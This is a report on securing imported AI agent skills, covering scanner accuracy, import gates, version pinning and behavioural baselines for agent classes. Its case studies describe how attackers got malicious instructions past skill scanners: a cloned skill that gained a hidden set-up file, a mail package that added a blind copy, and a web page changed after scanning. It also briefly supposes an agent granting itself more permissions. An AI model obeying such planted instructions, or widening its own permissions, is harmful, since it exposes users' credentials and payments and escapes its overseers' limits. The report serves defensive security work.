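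How much a clean result lowers the risk depends on the scanner. In the 1% example, BIV would pass about 9,690 skills, including seven malicious ones, so the chance that a passed skill is malicious would fall from 1% to 0.07%. VirusTotal, at its MalSkillBench rates, would miss 78 of the 100 malicious skills, and the chance would fall only to 0.8%.

### When several scanners look at the same skill

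Scanners rarely flag the same skills, so it is hard to rely on agreement between them. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared VirusTotal, a set of static rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector on ClawHub. At least one of the three flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills. For 81.9% of these, only one scanner raised an alarm, and all three flagged just 468.

The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that the registry's review labeled suspicious, but only 14 of the 206 labeled malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. A language model that had seen the scanners' results did the review, so these figures are better evidence of how the tools differ than of which one is right.

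Xiong and Zhang provide a better check on accuracy, because their two annotators labelled skills without seeing any scanner's output. They used a later ClawHub snapshot, in which the registry's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills:

| Scanner | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based scanner | 61% | 67% | 19% |
| Static rules | 22% | 75% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 15% |

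The annotators were concerned enough to call for human review of 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The precision figures are far higher than those in the base-rate calculation, partly because the annotators also flagged skills for reasons other than malice. The rates in the table imply that about 39% of the skills in this pool deserved a flag. If only 1% did, the model-based scanner's precision would be about 3%.

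Requiring scanners to agree makes each alarm more credible, but many more malicious skills go undetected. Guo and colleagues tested a rule that flagged a skill only if Sentry's scanner and two other tools all flagged it. The false-positive rate fell from 23.4% to less than 2%, while recall fell from 98.4% to about 36%. At a 1% base rate, precision would rise from 4% to around 20%, and about 64 of every 100 malicious skills would get through. Agreement is a sensible way to decide which alarms to read first, but it is dangerous to ignore alarms that only one or two tools raise.

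### What reviewers find when they follow up

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The paper describes these skills as classified malicious, which is too strong for ClawHub at least. ClawHub's model-based scanner had labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious in Xiong and Zhang's snapshot.

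Holzbauer and colleagues then re-examined 2,887 pairs, each consisting of a flagged skill and the GitHub project it came from. They checked whether the skill matched the project's code and documentation, and whether the project had a history of activity and users. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is strong evidence that many alarms have an innocent explanation, but it does not prove that the other 2,872 were harmless, because a malicious skill can match its project if the same attacker wrote both.

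False alarms often come from routine code. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Cisco's rules flagged a standard Python function for preparing text searches as an attempt to run hidden code, made-up passwords in test files as leaks, and an ordinary command for clearing a software cache as destructive.

In other cases the scanner correctly identifies a capability, but the user may want it. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that uses the user's existing login to copy meeting notes to the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, while the registry judged it clean. Both assessments are reasonable, because the skill handles sensitive material but does so openly.

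Workloft, a company that runs its own fleet of AI agents, has published two small field tests of SkillSpector, both run without the scanner's optional language model. The first, *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026), reports that nearly all of the 15 skills marked "do not install" were official plugins from the vendors of tools the company used every day. One prompt injection alarm flagged a passage that warned the agent against prompt injection.

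The second test covered 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) report 276 findings of high or critical severity, after setting aside 5,174 alerts that a single rule had raised about bundled software. They read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Of these findings, 269 were false alarms and seven were accurate, including four about older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly.

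They then planted ten malicious skills of their own. A rule that blocked any skill with a high or critical finding stopped nine of them. The tenth sent the machine's settings, which can include passwords and keys, to a remote server. SkillSpector flagged it but rated the finding medium, because its data tracing did not cover the skill's programming language. The same rule would have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless units, or 38%. If those rates held more widely and 1% of skills were malicious, only about 2.3% of blocked skills would be malicious. Ten planted skills are too few for a reliable estimate of recall, and the testers wrote the attacks themselves, but the false alarms came from real software in use at the company or listed in a plugin catalogue.

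### Blocking on any serious finding

One argument for automatic blocking is that a skill can do harm the first time it runs, so a warning read the next day may come too late. Another is that a fixed rule gives the same answer even when the person installing the skill is in a hurry. Blocking only skills with a high overall score reduces noise but can let real attacks through. SkillSpector's default verdict fails a skill only if its score is above 50, and it would have passed four of Workloft's ten planted skills.

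Churchill argues that a scanner should show people where to look and never block an installation, because the scanner would otherwise have removed much of the company's standard toolkit. People who see mostly false alarms also stop reading them, so the alarms no longer protect anyone. Koc and colleagues likewise say that SkillSpector's findings are advisory and should not block an installation by themselves.

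Yet less than six weeks after Churchill's post, Workloft adopted a rule that blocks any skill with a high or critical finding. The company still did not trust the scanner's judgement, so a block means "a human looks now", and that person can approve the skill. This seems the better policy for an organisation that imports a few skills at a time. At Workloft's false-positive rate, ten harmless skills would produce about four reviews, a modest amount of work before giving a stranger's instructions access to company data.

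Holding a skill for review is much easier to justify than rejecting it. Even with BIV, about 70% of rejections would be mistakes if 1% of skills were malicious. Some organisations may accept that, particularly if they can easily write the skill themselves or if a missed attack on the agent would do serious harm. But they should describe a rejected skill as unapproved, since the scan alone does not justify calling its author an attacker.

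The policy becomes unworkable at high volume. If ClawHub had held every skill with a serious finding, at the same 38% rate, it would have had over 25,000 skills waiting for review in May. It would need a scanner with far fewer false alarms, or a way to review the most credible alarms first. For a smaller organisation, the greater risk is probably complacency about skills that raise no alarm. One of Workloft's ten planted attacks would have got through, so a skill is worth reading before it receives a payment key, even when the scan is clean.

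## The decision to import, and skills that change after approval

A scanner produces findings, and the organisation then has to decide whether its agents may load the skill. Koc and colleagues conclude that skill security requires "layered governance, not single-scanner allow/block decisions". In practice, this means adding a third outcome between admitting a skill and refusing it:

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical evidence |
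|---|---|---|
| Admit | Named agents may load this exact version | Every check finished and none raised a serious concern |
| Review | No agent may load it until a named person decides | A high-severity finding, undeclared use of credentials or the network, or a check that failed or never finished |
| Refuse | The organisation does not import this version | Known malware, an attempted theft in the sandbox, or a capability the agent must not have |

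Review is for cases that a scanner can't settle. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, the documentation for a scanner that companies run on their own software repositories, calls behaviour suspicious if it could be malicious or harmless "depending on context not available to the scanner". For example, an invoice formatter might log in to an outside payment service, and only the billing team would know whether the company uses that service.

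In November, OpenClaw (2026) checked a listing with a weaker reason for review. The listing, a package of Salesforce templates, contained wording that matched a rule for detecting prompt injection. The registry's model classified the package as benign, but the registry still required human review. This was probably a false alarm, and a reviewer could clear it in a few minutes.

The decision also depends on how much power the skill has. ClawHub's *Security Audits* reports a risk level separately from the audit status, so a skill that publishes posts can do only what it claims and still carry medium risk. A clean skill for paying suppliers might be acceptable for a billing agent but not for a research agent, which has no reason to pay anyone.

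### The import gate

An import gate is a fixed series of checks between a public registry and an organisation's agents. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* describes most of the parts, and a sensible order would be:

1. Fix the exact version. Download the whole package and compute its hash, a checksum long enough that two different packages will practically never share one. The hash should cover scripts and reference files as well as SKILL.md.
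2. Scan that copy, and have someone read it. Anthropic's checklist has the reviewer read every file, look for instructions to hide actions from the user, list the commands the agent would run, and confirm where each web address leads.
3. Run it in a sandbox if its capabilities warrant that. Anthropic recommends running the scripts of every third-party skill this way. An organisation short of time could skip a style guide that has no scripts and needs no network access, but not a skill that handles credentials.
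4. Check it against the skills already on the agent. Anthropic calls for "coexistence" tests, but these measure performance, for instance whether a new skill with a broad description is activated for tasks that belong to another. The organisation has to add its own search for dangerous combinations.
5. Record who approved it, when, for which agents and on what evidence. Anthropic advises that the author of a skill should not be its reviewer.
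6. Store the approved copy in a private registry, let agents install only from there, and compare the hash again at installation.

The team pins the skill's version first because otherwise it could scan one copy and install another. An audit record on skills.sh (2026), a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel, identifies the exact version of the code the auditor examined and gives the time, 10:23 on 16 February. If the author had changed the skill at 10:24, the record would have been accurate only for the old code.

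Teams can also end up without a fixed version by accident. When a request to Anthropic's API names a skill without a version number, the agent gets the latest version. Anyone in the same workspace who uploads a new version therefore changes what the production agents run.

### Who scans skills today

At first, ClawHub scanned skills only with VirusTotal. Under the arrangement OpenClaw announced in February 2026, VirusTotal checked each package against known malware and used a language model to summarise what the code did. ClawHub approved benign skills, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones, and rescanned everything daily. ClawHub changed this process in early June, according to *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (Mitchell, 2026). Static rules, VirusTotal and SkillSpector now check each new version before publication, and a model uses their results and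 the publisher's history to reach a verdict.

The main arrangements differ in when they scan and in what happens to a flagged skill:

| Arrangement | When it scans | Possible results | Effect of the worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Before publishing each version | Pass, review, warn or malicious | Users see "Do not install" |
| skills.sh | After publication, through Gen, Socket and Snyk | Pass, warn or fail from each company | Hidden from search, but still reachable by direct link |
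| JFrog (beta) | On upload to a company's own repository | Safe, suspicious or malicious | Download blocked, if the company has set that policy |
| Anthropic, Enterprise plans | On upload or edit | Pass, warn or fail | Blocked unless an authorised person allows it |

None of these arrangements blocks a skill with a middling scan result by default. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* explains that a skill with a warning stays usable once the user acknowledges a banner. JFrog's example policy for suspicious skills only alerts the security team. An organisation that wants these skills reviewed before use has to block them itself until someone decides whether to allow them.

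The three companies that audit skills.sh also look for different things. According to skills.sh's *Auditing Skills*, Gen looks mainly for prompt injection, data theft and dangerous commands, Socket for risky software dependencies, and Snyk for poor handling of credentials and outside content. A skill that passes all three audits has therefore been checked for different problems, not three times for the same one. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* adds that the registry's installation tool displays the results before a user adds a skill.

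Anthropic's scan has the longest list of exceptions. It does not cover:

- skills already in the organisation when scanning was turned on
- skills that users create with Claude
- skills uploaded through the API
- skills shared through an MCP server, or MCP servers themselves
- organisations with certain data-handling arrangements, such as those for US health records

The setting is on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen otherwise before 2 October 2026. Such an organisation could easily assume that all its skills have been scanned, when its older ones never have. Smaller companies on the Team plan don't get the scan, as Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) points out. Anthropic also says the scan looks for deliberate misuse, so a carelessly written skill that obeys directions printed on an invoice may pass.

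### Four verification levels

Approving a skill doesn't settle how often the agent should stop and ask a person while using it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes basing this on how thoroughly the skill has been verified. Each skill would carry a signed manifest that lists its permitted capabilities and gives one of four verification levels.

The levels control irreversible actions, which are those the agent's software cannot undo by itself, such as sending an email, paying a supplier or deleting a file from someone else's server. Editing a file is reversible if the software holds the change in memory until it is confirmed.

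| Level | Basis | When a person must approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Every time |
| Declared | An authorised reviewer vouches that the skill stays within its listed capabilities | When the action is not on the list |
| Tested | The skill also passed a test with agents prompted to be destructive | When the action is not on the list |
| Formal | Software can check a proof that the skill stays within its list | When the action is not on the list |

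Metere argues that people who see a prompt for every irreversible action soon approve the prompts without reading them. If an unverified invoice formatter overwrites 200 files, it produces 200 prompts, and the reviewer could easily approve a harmful request among them. At the declared level, the same job produces no prompts if the manifest lists overwriting files in that folder, so the reviewer can focus on unexpected actions.

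The argument is good, but the scheme removes most of its approval prompts at the declared level, on the word of one reviewer, and removes no more at the tested level. A payment skill could therefore pay suppliers without anyone's approval before it had passed a single test. An organisation would do better to use the declared level for file changes and keep a separate approval rule for payments at every level. Metere's paper is also inconsistent about actions outside the list. In one passage the software denies them outright, while in another a person can approve them.

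The test for the third level compares a record of the changes to a set of files with a record of the actions that the system approved and carried out. Every change must match an approved action, and vice versa. At the tested level, the software repeats this comparison during real sessions and stops the session if the records don't match.

In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison raised no false alarms and missed none of the planted faults, but those faults were all of the four types it is designed to catch, such as a change with no approval or an action on the wrong file. The comparison checks the type of action and its target but not the content, so the records would still match if the invoice formatter swapped a bank account number, or if an agent paid the right supplier the wrong amount. Metere acknowledges this limit, which matters a great deal for a billing agent.

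Metere called the formal level "aspirational" in May 2026 and proposed a way to reach it eight days later in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*. The proof would establish only that every capability used in a session is on the declared list, so a skill that declared everything it needed to steal a payment key could still have a valid proof. Metere has so far demonstrated the method on one sample skill, using software that his company develops.

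A tested skill keeps its level only while its contents match the tested hash. Any edit, including one by the agent itself, voids the result. This rule is worth adopting even without the rest of the scheme, because an approval applies only to one version at one time.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

The package postmark-mcp shows how an approval made in good faith can go out of date, although it was an MCP server rather than a skill. It let agents send email through the Postmark email service. Its publisher put it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and had no connection with Postmark, as the company later confirmed.

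The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp worked as users expected. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September 2025. That version added one line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. These emails could include invoices and password resets.

A reviewer who judged version 1.0.15 harmless would have been right. An organisation that pinned that version would have stayed safe, while one that updated automatically would have started leaking its email. Comparing the two versions would have made the problem easy to find, because the reviewer would have had only one line to explain.

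Koi, which discovered the change, estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, each at a different organisation. ThaiCERT reports only about 1,640 downloads in total, so the estimate is little more than a guess. Koi also pointed out that deleting the package from npm did not remove copies already installed, so an organisation needs its own record of which agents have a package in order to remove it.

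### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker used the same approach on skills.sh in the summer of 2026. On 2 July, the attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, into a repository with a nearly identical name. By 5 July, the copied skills were listed on skills.sh, still identical to the genuine ones, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

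On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious set-up document in seven places. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, but an agent that opened the document would find instructions to download and run a program that collected passwords and keys. The skills were trending that day and again later in the month. By 2 August, skills.sh showed 1.7 million installs for the whole family. That figure combines the counts for many related skills and does not measure separate users, so nobody knows how many victims there were.

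Vercel and GitHub removed everything within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but the skills had been malicious for 22 days. Two Python packages from the same attacker lasted less than two hours each before someone identified them as malware. The skills.sh registry hides skills from its rankings if its audits flag them as malicious, so the audits apparently didn't flag these. The audits may have been run on the earlier, clean files.

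An approved copy from 5 July would have remained harmless. But a team that tracked only SKILL.md could have missed the harmful change, because the command was in another file. A hash has to cover the entire package, including files added later.

### A web page that changed after the scan

Even a hash of the whole package would not have stopped the skill in a test by the security company AIR, published on 22 June 2026. The skill offered to build web pages with Google's Stitch design tool and told the agent to follow set-up instructions on a website that AIR controlled (The Hacker News, 2026). The website at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. The scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh all marked the skill as safe.

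AIR got the skill accepted into a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars and advertised it on Instagram. After people installed the skill, the company replaced the web page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal's script could have done anything the agent was able to do.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody else has confirmed this figure, and AIR was launching a marketplace for vetted skills at the time. The method is better supported, because Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's acceptance on GitHub and found the file still available there in September.

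The skill's files did not change in the switch, so a hash check would have passed both times, and a second scan would probably have given the same clean result.

### Rules for approved skills

These cases support three rules. The organisation should approve a skill by the hash of its contents, since a skill's name and listing can stay the same while its files change. It should scan the skill again whenever the hash changes, even if the author describes the update as a spelling correction. And it should either forbid skills from fetching instructions at run time or control those instructions separately.

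An exception made for one version of a skill should not carry over to the next. In Anthropic's scanner, for example, when an administrator selects "Allow anyway" for a blocked skill, the permission applies only to that version.

Rescanning unchanged skills from time to time is also worthwhile, because updated scanners can detect new malware. Under its February arrangement, ClawHub did this daily. Uploading the same skill to Anthropic's scanner again does not rescan it, because the service returns the stored result.

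The rule about fetched instructions should distinguish them from data. If a billing skill downloads today's exchange rates, the organisation can approve the address and check that the reply contains only numbers. Approving the address is not enough when a skill has the agent follow instructions on a web page, because AIR changed the page without changing the address. The safest solution is to copy the page into the package, where the hash and the scan will cover it.

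Some skills fall in between. A research skill has to read web pages that nobody has reviewed, and any of them could contain a prompt injection. The skill would be useless if it couldn't read those pages. The organisation can still refuse a version that tells the agent to follow instructions found on them, and limit what the agent can do after reading them.

Network settings should enforce the rule, because an agent may not reliably follow a written instruction to avoid certain sites. The rule will inconvenience many users. AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that take instructions from unverified outside sources, with 6.7 million installations in total, according to SiliconANGLE. AIR sells protection against this problem, so its count may be too high, but even a much smaller number would include skills that people want.

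### Slower security fixes

Pinning skills to approved versions also delays good changes. Anthropic advises organisations to treat every update as "a new deployment requiring full security review", and until that review ends, agents keep using the old version and any flaws it has. If the author of an invoice skill corrects a dangerous instruction on Monday and the review finishes on Friday, the billing agent runs for four days with a weakness that the update may have revealed to attackers.

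Most of this delay comes from human review. The automatic checks are quick, with Anthropic's scan usually taking one or two minutes and a typical sandbox run two or three. If an organisation has 30 skills that each change once a month, about 11 of the 30 monthly updates would need a person's attention at Workloft's false-positive rate.

Reviewers can save time by reading only what has changed, as long as the scanner still examines the whole package. They can also handle security fixes before other updates. Anthropic recommends keeping the previous version in case a new one fails, but after a security fix, reverting to it would restore the flaw.

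Some teams may prefer to wait a week before adopting any new version, hoping someone else will discover an attack first. This would have worked for the two malicious Python packages, but not for the cloned Paperclip skills, which remained available for three weeks after they turned malicious.

When a serious flaw in a skill becomes public, the organisation can suspend the skill until the review is finished. This avoids both the known flaw and the unreviewed code, but staff have to do some work by hand. A billing team, for example, can usually format its own invoices for a few days.

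## Agent classes and what is normal for each

A research agent may visit 60 unfamiliar websites in a morning, but a billing agent that did so would need urgent attention. Normal patterns differ so much between types of agent that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections, according to *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS suggests measuring outgoing email for a customer-support agent, commands run for a coding agent, and the number of queries for a data-analysis agent.

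Pillar Security's *Missing Agent-Specific Anomaly Detection* gives the example of a coding agent that normally makes five tool calls per session. When a compromised session makes 200, monitoring raises no alarm because it has no baseline for that agent.

### What puts two agents in the same class

An agent class is a group of agents with the same job, permissions and access to data. Job titles are a poor guide to this. "Finance assistant" could mean an agent that drafts payment reminders or one that pays suppliers. It is better to compare agents on four points:

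- **Authority:** what the agent can do without asking anyone, and up to what amount
- **Data:** what it can read, especially secrets and personal records
- **Outside contacts:** which outside systems and people it can reach, and whether strangers can send it text
- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo its actions

IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, assesses an agent's risk using similar factors, including the scope and reversibility of its actions and its level of autonomy. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* also lists exposure to sensitive data and links to outside systems among the framework's factors.

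Two payment agents with the same limits and access can share a class even if they pay suppliers in different countries and work for different departments. An agent that prepares payments for a person to release belongs in a different class from one that releases them itself, even if both use the same tools and data, because a person can correct the first agent's mistakes before any money leaves the company.

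Narrow classes describe their members more accurately, but a class of two or three agents gives little basis for comparison. An organisation should split a class when its members need different permissions, and otherwise keep it together.

### A billing agent and a research agent

The following profiles are an illustration with invented figures. An organisation would write its own from its permission settings and activity records.

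| | Billing agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Invoice reader, accounting system, payment system | Web search, browser, document editor |
| Destinations | Six approved addresses, including the bank's | Any public website, often 50 to 300 a day |
| Data read | Invoices, supplier bank details, payment key | Public pages and one project folder |
| Amounts | 35 to 60 payments a day, mostly under €2,000 | No payments |
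| Timing | Weekdays from 8:00 to 18:00, busiest at month-end | Any hour, in bursts |
| Writes | Ledger entries and payments, which are hard to reverse | Notes and reports, which are easy to correct |
| Capabilities permitted to imported skills | Read, write and list project files; compress; make web requests to the approved addresses | Read, write and list project files; make web requests to public sites; run programs in a sandbox |

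The last row covers only imported skills. The billing agent uses the payment key through its own payment tool, so an imported invoice formatter has no reason to read the key.

The research agent has wide access to the web but no access to confidential data. If it could also read supplier bank details, a prompt injection on any web page might cause it to leak them. An organisation that wants to give it such data should first restrict where it can connect.

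### The import rule

An organisation should import a skill for an agent class only if the class permits all the skill's actual capabilities. If *A* is the set of the skill's actual capabilities, as in BIV, and *P* is the set the class permits, then *A* minus *P* must be empty. The rule doesn't depend on the skill's description, so it can exclude a skill whose description is completely accurate.

One such skill, the citation-management skill in *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), helps an agent check whether the references in a bibliography are real. It has the agent search Google Scholar and PubMed, look up each entry on Crossref (a registry of scholarly publications), and run a validation script. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the skill reads project files, makes web requests and runs a program, and the agent writes its answer to a file.

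All of this is acceptable for the research agent above. The skill fails for the billing agent both because it runs a program and because it contacts addresses that are not on the approved list. It isn't malicious, but no improvement to its description would make it suitable for billing.

The billing team must include destinations in its rule. If the profile permitted web requests to any site, the part of the skill that contacts scholarly databases would pass. The team also needs to enforce the list in its network settings, because a scan of the skill could not have found every destination. In three runs that Bühler and colleagues describe in detail, the agent contacted OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, neither of which appears in the skill. In one run it also tried Bing and DuckDuckGo after other searches had failed.

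*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes software that could apply such rules while an agent is running. The software combines a workspace's default permissions, the permissions in a skill's manifest and the user's approvals, and denies any action that none of them authorises. An organisation could give each class its own defaults. In tests on three agents, SkillGuard reduced the success rate of malicious instructions that suited their context from 35.3% to 20.7%, and of obvious ones from 36.7% to 18.0%, so many attacks still worked. Pan and colleagues concluded that some high-risk permissions need lists of approved targets, which supports including destinations in the rule.

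The organisation still has to check for dangerous combinations, because skills that each stay within *P* can be harmful together. It can reduce this work by leaving such combinations out of *P*.

### Three baselines

The import rule limits what a skill can do. A baseline records what agents normally do within those limits, so that monitoring can find anomalies, meaning activity that departs from it. There are three common comparisons:

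| Baseline | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | An agent that usually makes 40 payments a day makes 58 | An agent that has behaved badly since its first day |
| Its class | One billing agent makes 140 payments while the others make about 50 | A change that affects the whole class, or one that stays within the class's usual range |
| The whole organisation | An agent contacts an address that no other agent has ever used | A billing agent that browses the web as much as a research agent |

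Sentinel, Microsoft's security-monitoring service, uses all three to monitor accounts. According to Microsoft's documentation, anomalies found by another group of Sentinel's detectors, which use machine learning, "don't necessarily indicate malicious or even suspicious behavior by themselves". A billing agent that makes 58 payments may be covering for another agent that is out of service.

The class baseline needs the most care, because a poor choice of class makes every comparison misleading. In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gives marketing, finance and research staff separate baselines. They point out that a person's own baseline cannot show whether that person's normal behaviour is itself unusual. An agent's own baseline has the same limitation.

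A baseline must also be detailed enough to show the harm. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large technology company and its security logs. The paper's detectors missed bulk data theft that was visible in a single log until Canale added a separate baseline for each identity, database table and hour. They then found 29 of 39 cases. The equivalent for a billing agent would be to count supplier records separately from invoices. Otherwise, an agent could read every supplier's bank details once and stay within its usual daily total.

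### The peer score

Ghantasala and colleagues give a formula for comparing one member of a group with the rest:

peer score = (agent's value − class median) ÷ (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation measures how far members typically are from the class median. It is the median of the members' distances from the class median, with distances above and below both counted as positive. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the values follow a bell curve.

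Suppose nine billing agents make the following numbers of payments in a day:

38, 41, 44, 46, 50, 52, 55, 58, 140

1. The median is 50.
2. The distances from 50, in order of size, are 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 90. Their median is 6.
3. The divisor is 1.4826 × 6 = 8.9.
4. The busiest agent's score is (140 − 50) ÷ 8.9 = 10.1. The agent that made 58 payments scores 0.9.

The more familiar method subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Here it would give the busiest agent a score of only 2.6, because that agent's own payments raise both the mean and the standard deviation. In a group of nine, no member can score above 2.67 by this method, however extreme its behaviour, so an alarm set to go off at 3 never would.

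The peer score fails when most members of a class have the same value. If eight billing agents each contact six addresses and the ninth contacts seven, the median absolute deviation is zero. Ghantasala and colleagues add a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but the ninth agent's score then depends almost entirely on that number. A fixed list of addresses works better for this measurement.

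There is also little evidence that peer scores improve detection. Ghantasala and colleagues tested their system on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where security testers had carried out real intrusions. Their detector scored 0.73 for ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two simpler methods scored 0.76. Without peer scores, the detector's accuracy rose to 0.77, but it found fewer intrusions among its ten most suspicious cases each day. The records covered people rather than agents, and the researchers had to guess peer groups from activity because the data lacked job roles. Known agent classes might work better, but nobody has shown this yet.

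### Order as well as volume

A baseline also has to record the order of an agent's actions. A billing agent might normally read an invoice, match it to a purchase order, get approval and then pay. If it pays before getting approval, the number and amount of its payments may still be normal.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a system that learns such sequences from records of an agent's tool calls. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. The method has four steps:

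1. Arrange the tools in levels, based on the order in which the agent uses them during normal work. Tools that it can use in either order share a level.
2. Divide each past task into short sequences that follow those levels.
3. Have a language model summarise similar sequences as rules, each linking an action to the conditions in which it normally occurs.
4. Check new activity against the known sequences, and then against the conditions.

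For the billing agent, the sequence check would flag a payment made before approval. The condition check might flag a payment that followed the usual steps but went to a bank account the supplier had never used.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that submits purchase requests. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal records and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal records contained a malicious sequence that had not appeared before. The others followed a familiar sequence but made no sense for the task.

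The purchasing agent is the closer match to billing. The table compares TraceAegis with the same language models judging the records without it. The counts come from the published rates, which imply that the test used 300 normal records:

| Model | Abnormal records found, model alone (of 300) | Found with TraceAegis | False alarms, model alone (of 300) | False alarms with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
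| DeepSeek-V3 | 227 | 280 | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 147 | 280 | 7 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 226 | 279 | 8 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 117 | 259 | 14 | 3 |

TraceAegis found many more abnormal records with every model, but it usually raised more false alarms. With DeepSeek-V3, the false-positive rate was 7%, so a billing agent that handled 45 invoices a day would trigger about three false alarms daily.

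On the clinic agent, again with DeepSeek-V3, the F1 score fell from 0.965 for the full system to 0.908 without the rules about conditions, and to 0.756 without the levels. The team also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It detected 132 of the 140 sequences that the team had deliberately altered. In one of the altered sequences, the agent wrote its report before verifying the findings. The published results do not include the false-positive rate for this test.

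All three agents followed fairly fixed procedures. A research agent has more ways to do the same job, so a strict baseline of its sequences would probably raise many false alarms. To measure how much an agent varies, Bühler and colleagues ran it three times on each of 77 tasks and compared the commands it ran, the files it used and the addresses it contacted. Repeated runs of the same task with one model had an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sets that included a run of a very different task averaged 0.30.

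In the three runs with the citation skill, similarity was 0.46 for commands, 0.72 for files and 0.74 for addresses. The agent found the fabricated references in all three runs. Three runs of one task are too few to be sure, but it seems sensible to give more weight to the files and addresses a research agent uses than to its exact commands.

Canale notes that a sequence baseline model in the simulation checks the order of steps but not their timing. A billing agent that followed every step correctly, but did so 140 times at three in the morning, would pass. An organisation therefore also needs baselines for volume and timing.

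### How much history a baseline needs

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before relying on a baseline. It also recommends updating the baseline regularly, using weekly windows for agents that change often and monthly or longer windows for stable ones. Without updates, legitimate changes accumulate until every day's behavior looks unusual.

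Two weeks of baseline data may be enough for a research agent, but it is too short for most billing agents because it may not include a month-end, and even four weeks can include only one. A billing team should wait for at least two month-ends if it can, and compare each with earlier month-ends rather than with ordinary days. Microsoft says Sentinel's baselines range from 10 days to six months.

Ghantasala and colleagues suggest recording expected events, such as a finance department's work at the end of a quarter, so that they do not raise alarms. Each exception should describe the specific change expected, such as more payments than usual to existing suppliers on 31 March. An exception for all billing anomalies on that date would let an attacker tamper with billing that day without raising an alarm.

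### A new agent

A new billing agent has no history, so its first payment, first supplier and first login would all look unusual. Ghantasala and colleagues handle this by combining the agent's record with that of its class:

baseline = [*n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)] × agent's average + [*k* ÷ (*n* + *k*)] × class average

Here *n* is the number of events recorded for the agent, and *k* controls how quickly the baseline moves from the class average towards the agent's own. Suppose *k* is 100, the class's average payment is €400, and the new agent has made 25 payments averaging €900. Its baseline is (0.2 × €900) + (0.8 × €400) = €500. After 300 payments with the same average, the baseline would be €775.

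The method gradually adjusts to larger invoices from this agent, but it would adjust to a thief's larger payments in the same way. A fixed payment limit should therefore apply from the first day. Ghantasala and colleagues also turn off alerts about new addresses and devices until the agent has some history. That is fine for a research agent, but a billing agent already has a list of approved addresses, and monitoring should enforce it immediately.

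If the whole agent class is new, there is no existing baseline to borrow, so the organisation has to start with a written profile and what it learned from sandbox runs.

### An agent with two jobs

Suppose one agent researches suppliers in the morning and pays them in the afternoon. With a single baseline for both jobs, visits to 200 websites would count as normal even during a payment run. The agent would also have access to the payment key while reading text from strangers.

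The best solution is to use two agents. The research agent can pass a short report to the billing agent, which should treat it as information, not instructions. If the organisation must keep a single agent, it can give each session one job, with only the permissions and credentials for that job, and compare the session with the agent class that matches the job.

*SkillScope* (2026) explains that permissions should depend on the task because even a legitimate skill may take actions the current task doesn't require. A skill that checks a supplier's bank details may have good reason to read them before a payment, but not while the agent is comparing prices.

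The agent should not choose its own class. Metere makes a similar point about verification levels, which the operator sets before a session and the software never raises during it. Otherwise, an agent could justify giving itself more permissions. For the same reason, a prompt injection on a supplier's website should not be able to turn a research session into a billing session.

If the organisation can't separate the jobs, it should put the agent in the billing class, because making payments is the most dangerous thing the agent can do. The citation skill would then fail the import rule, even though it would help with half the agent's work.

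### A model upgrade

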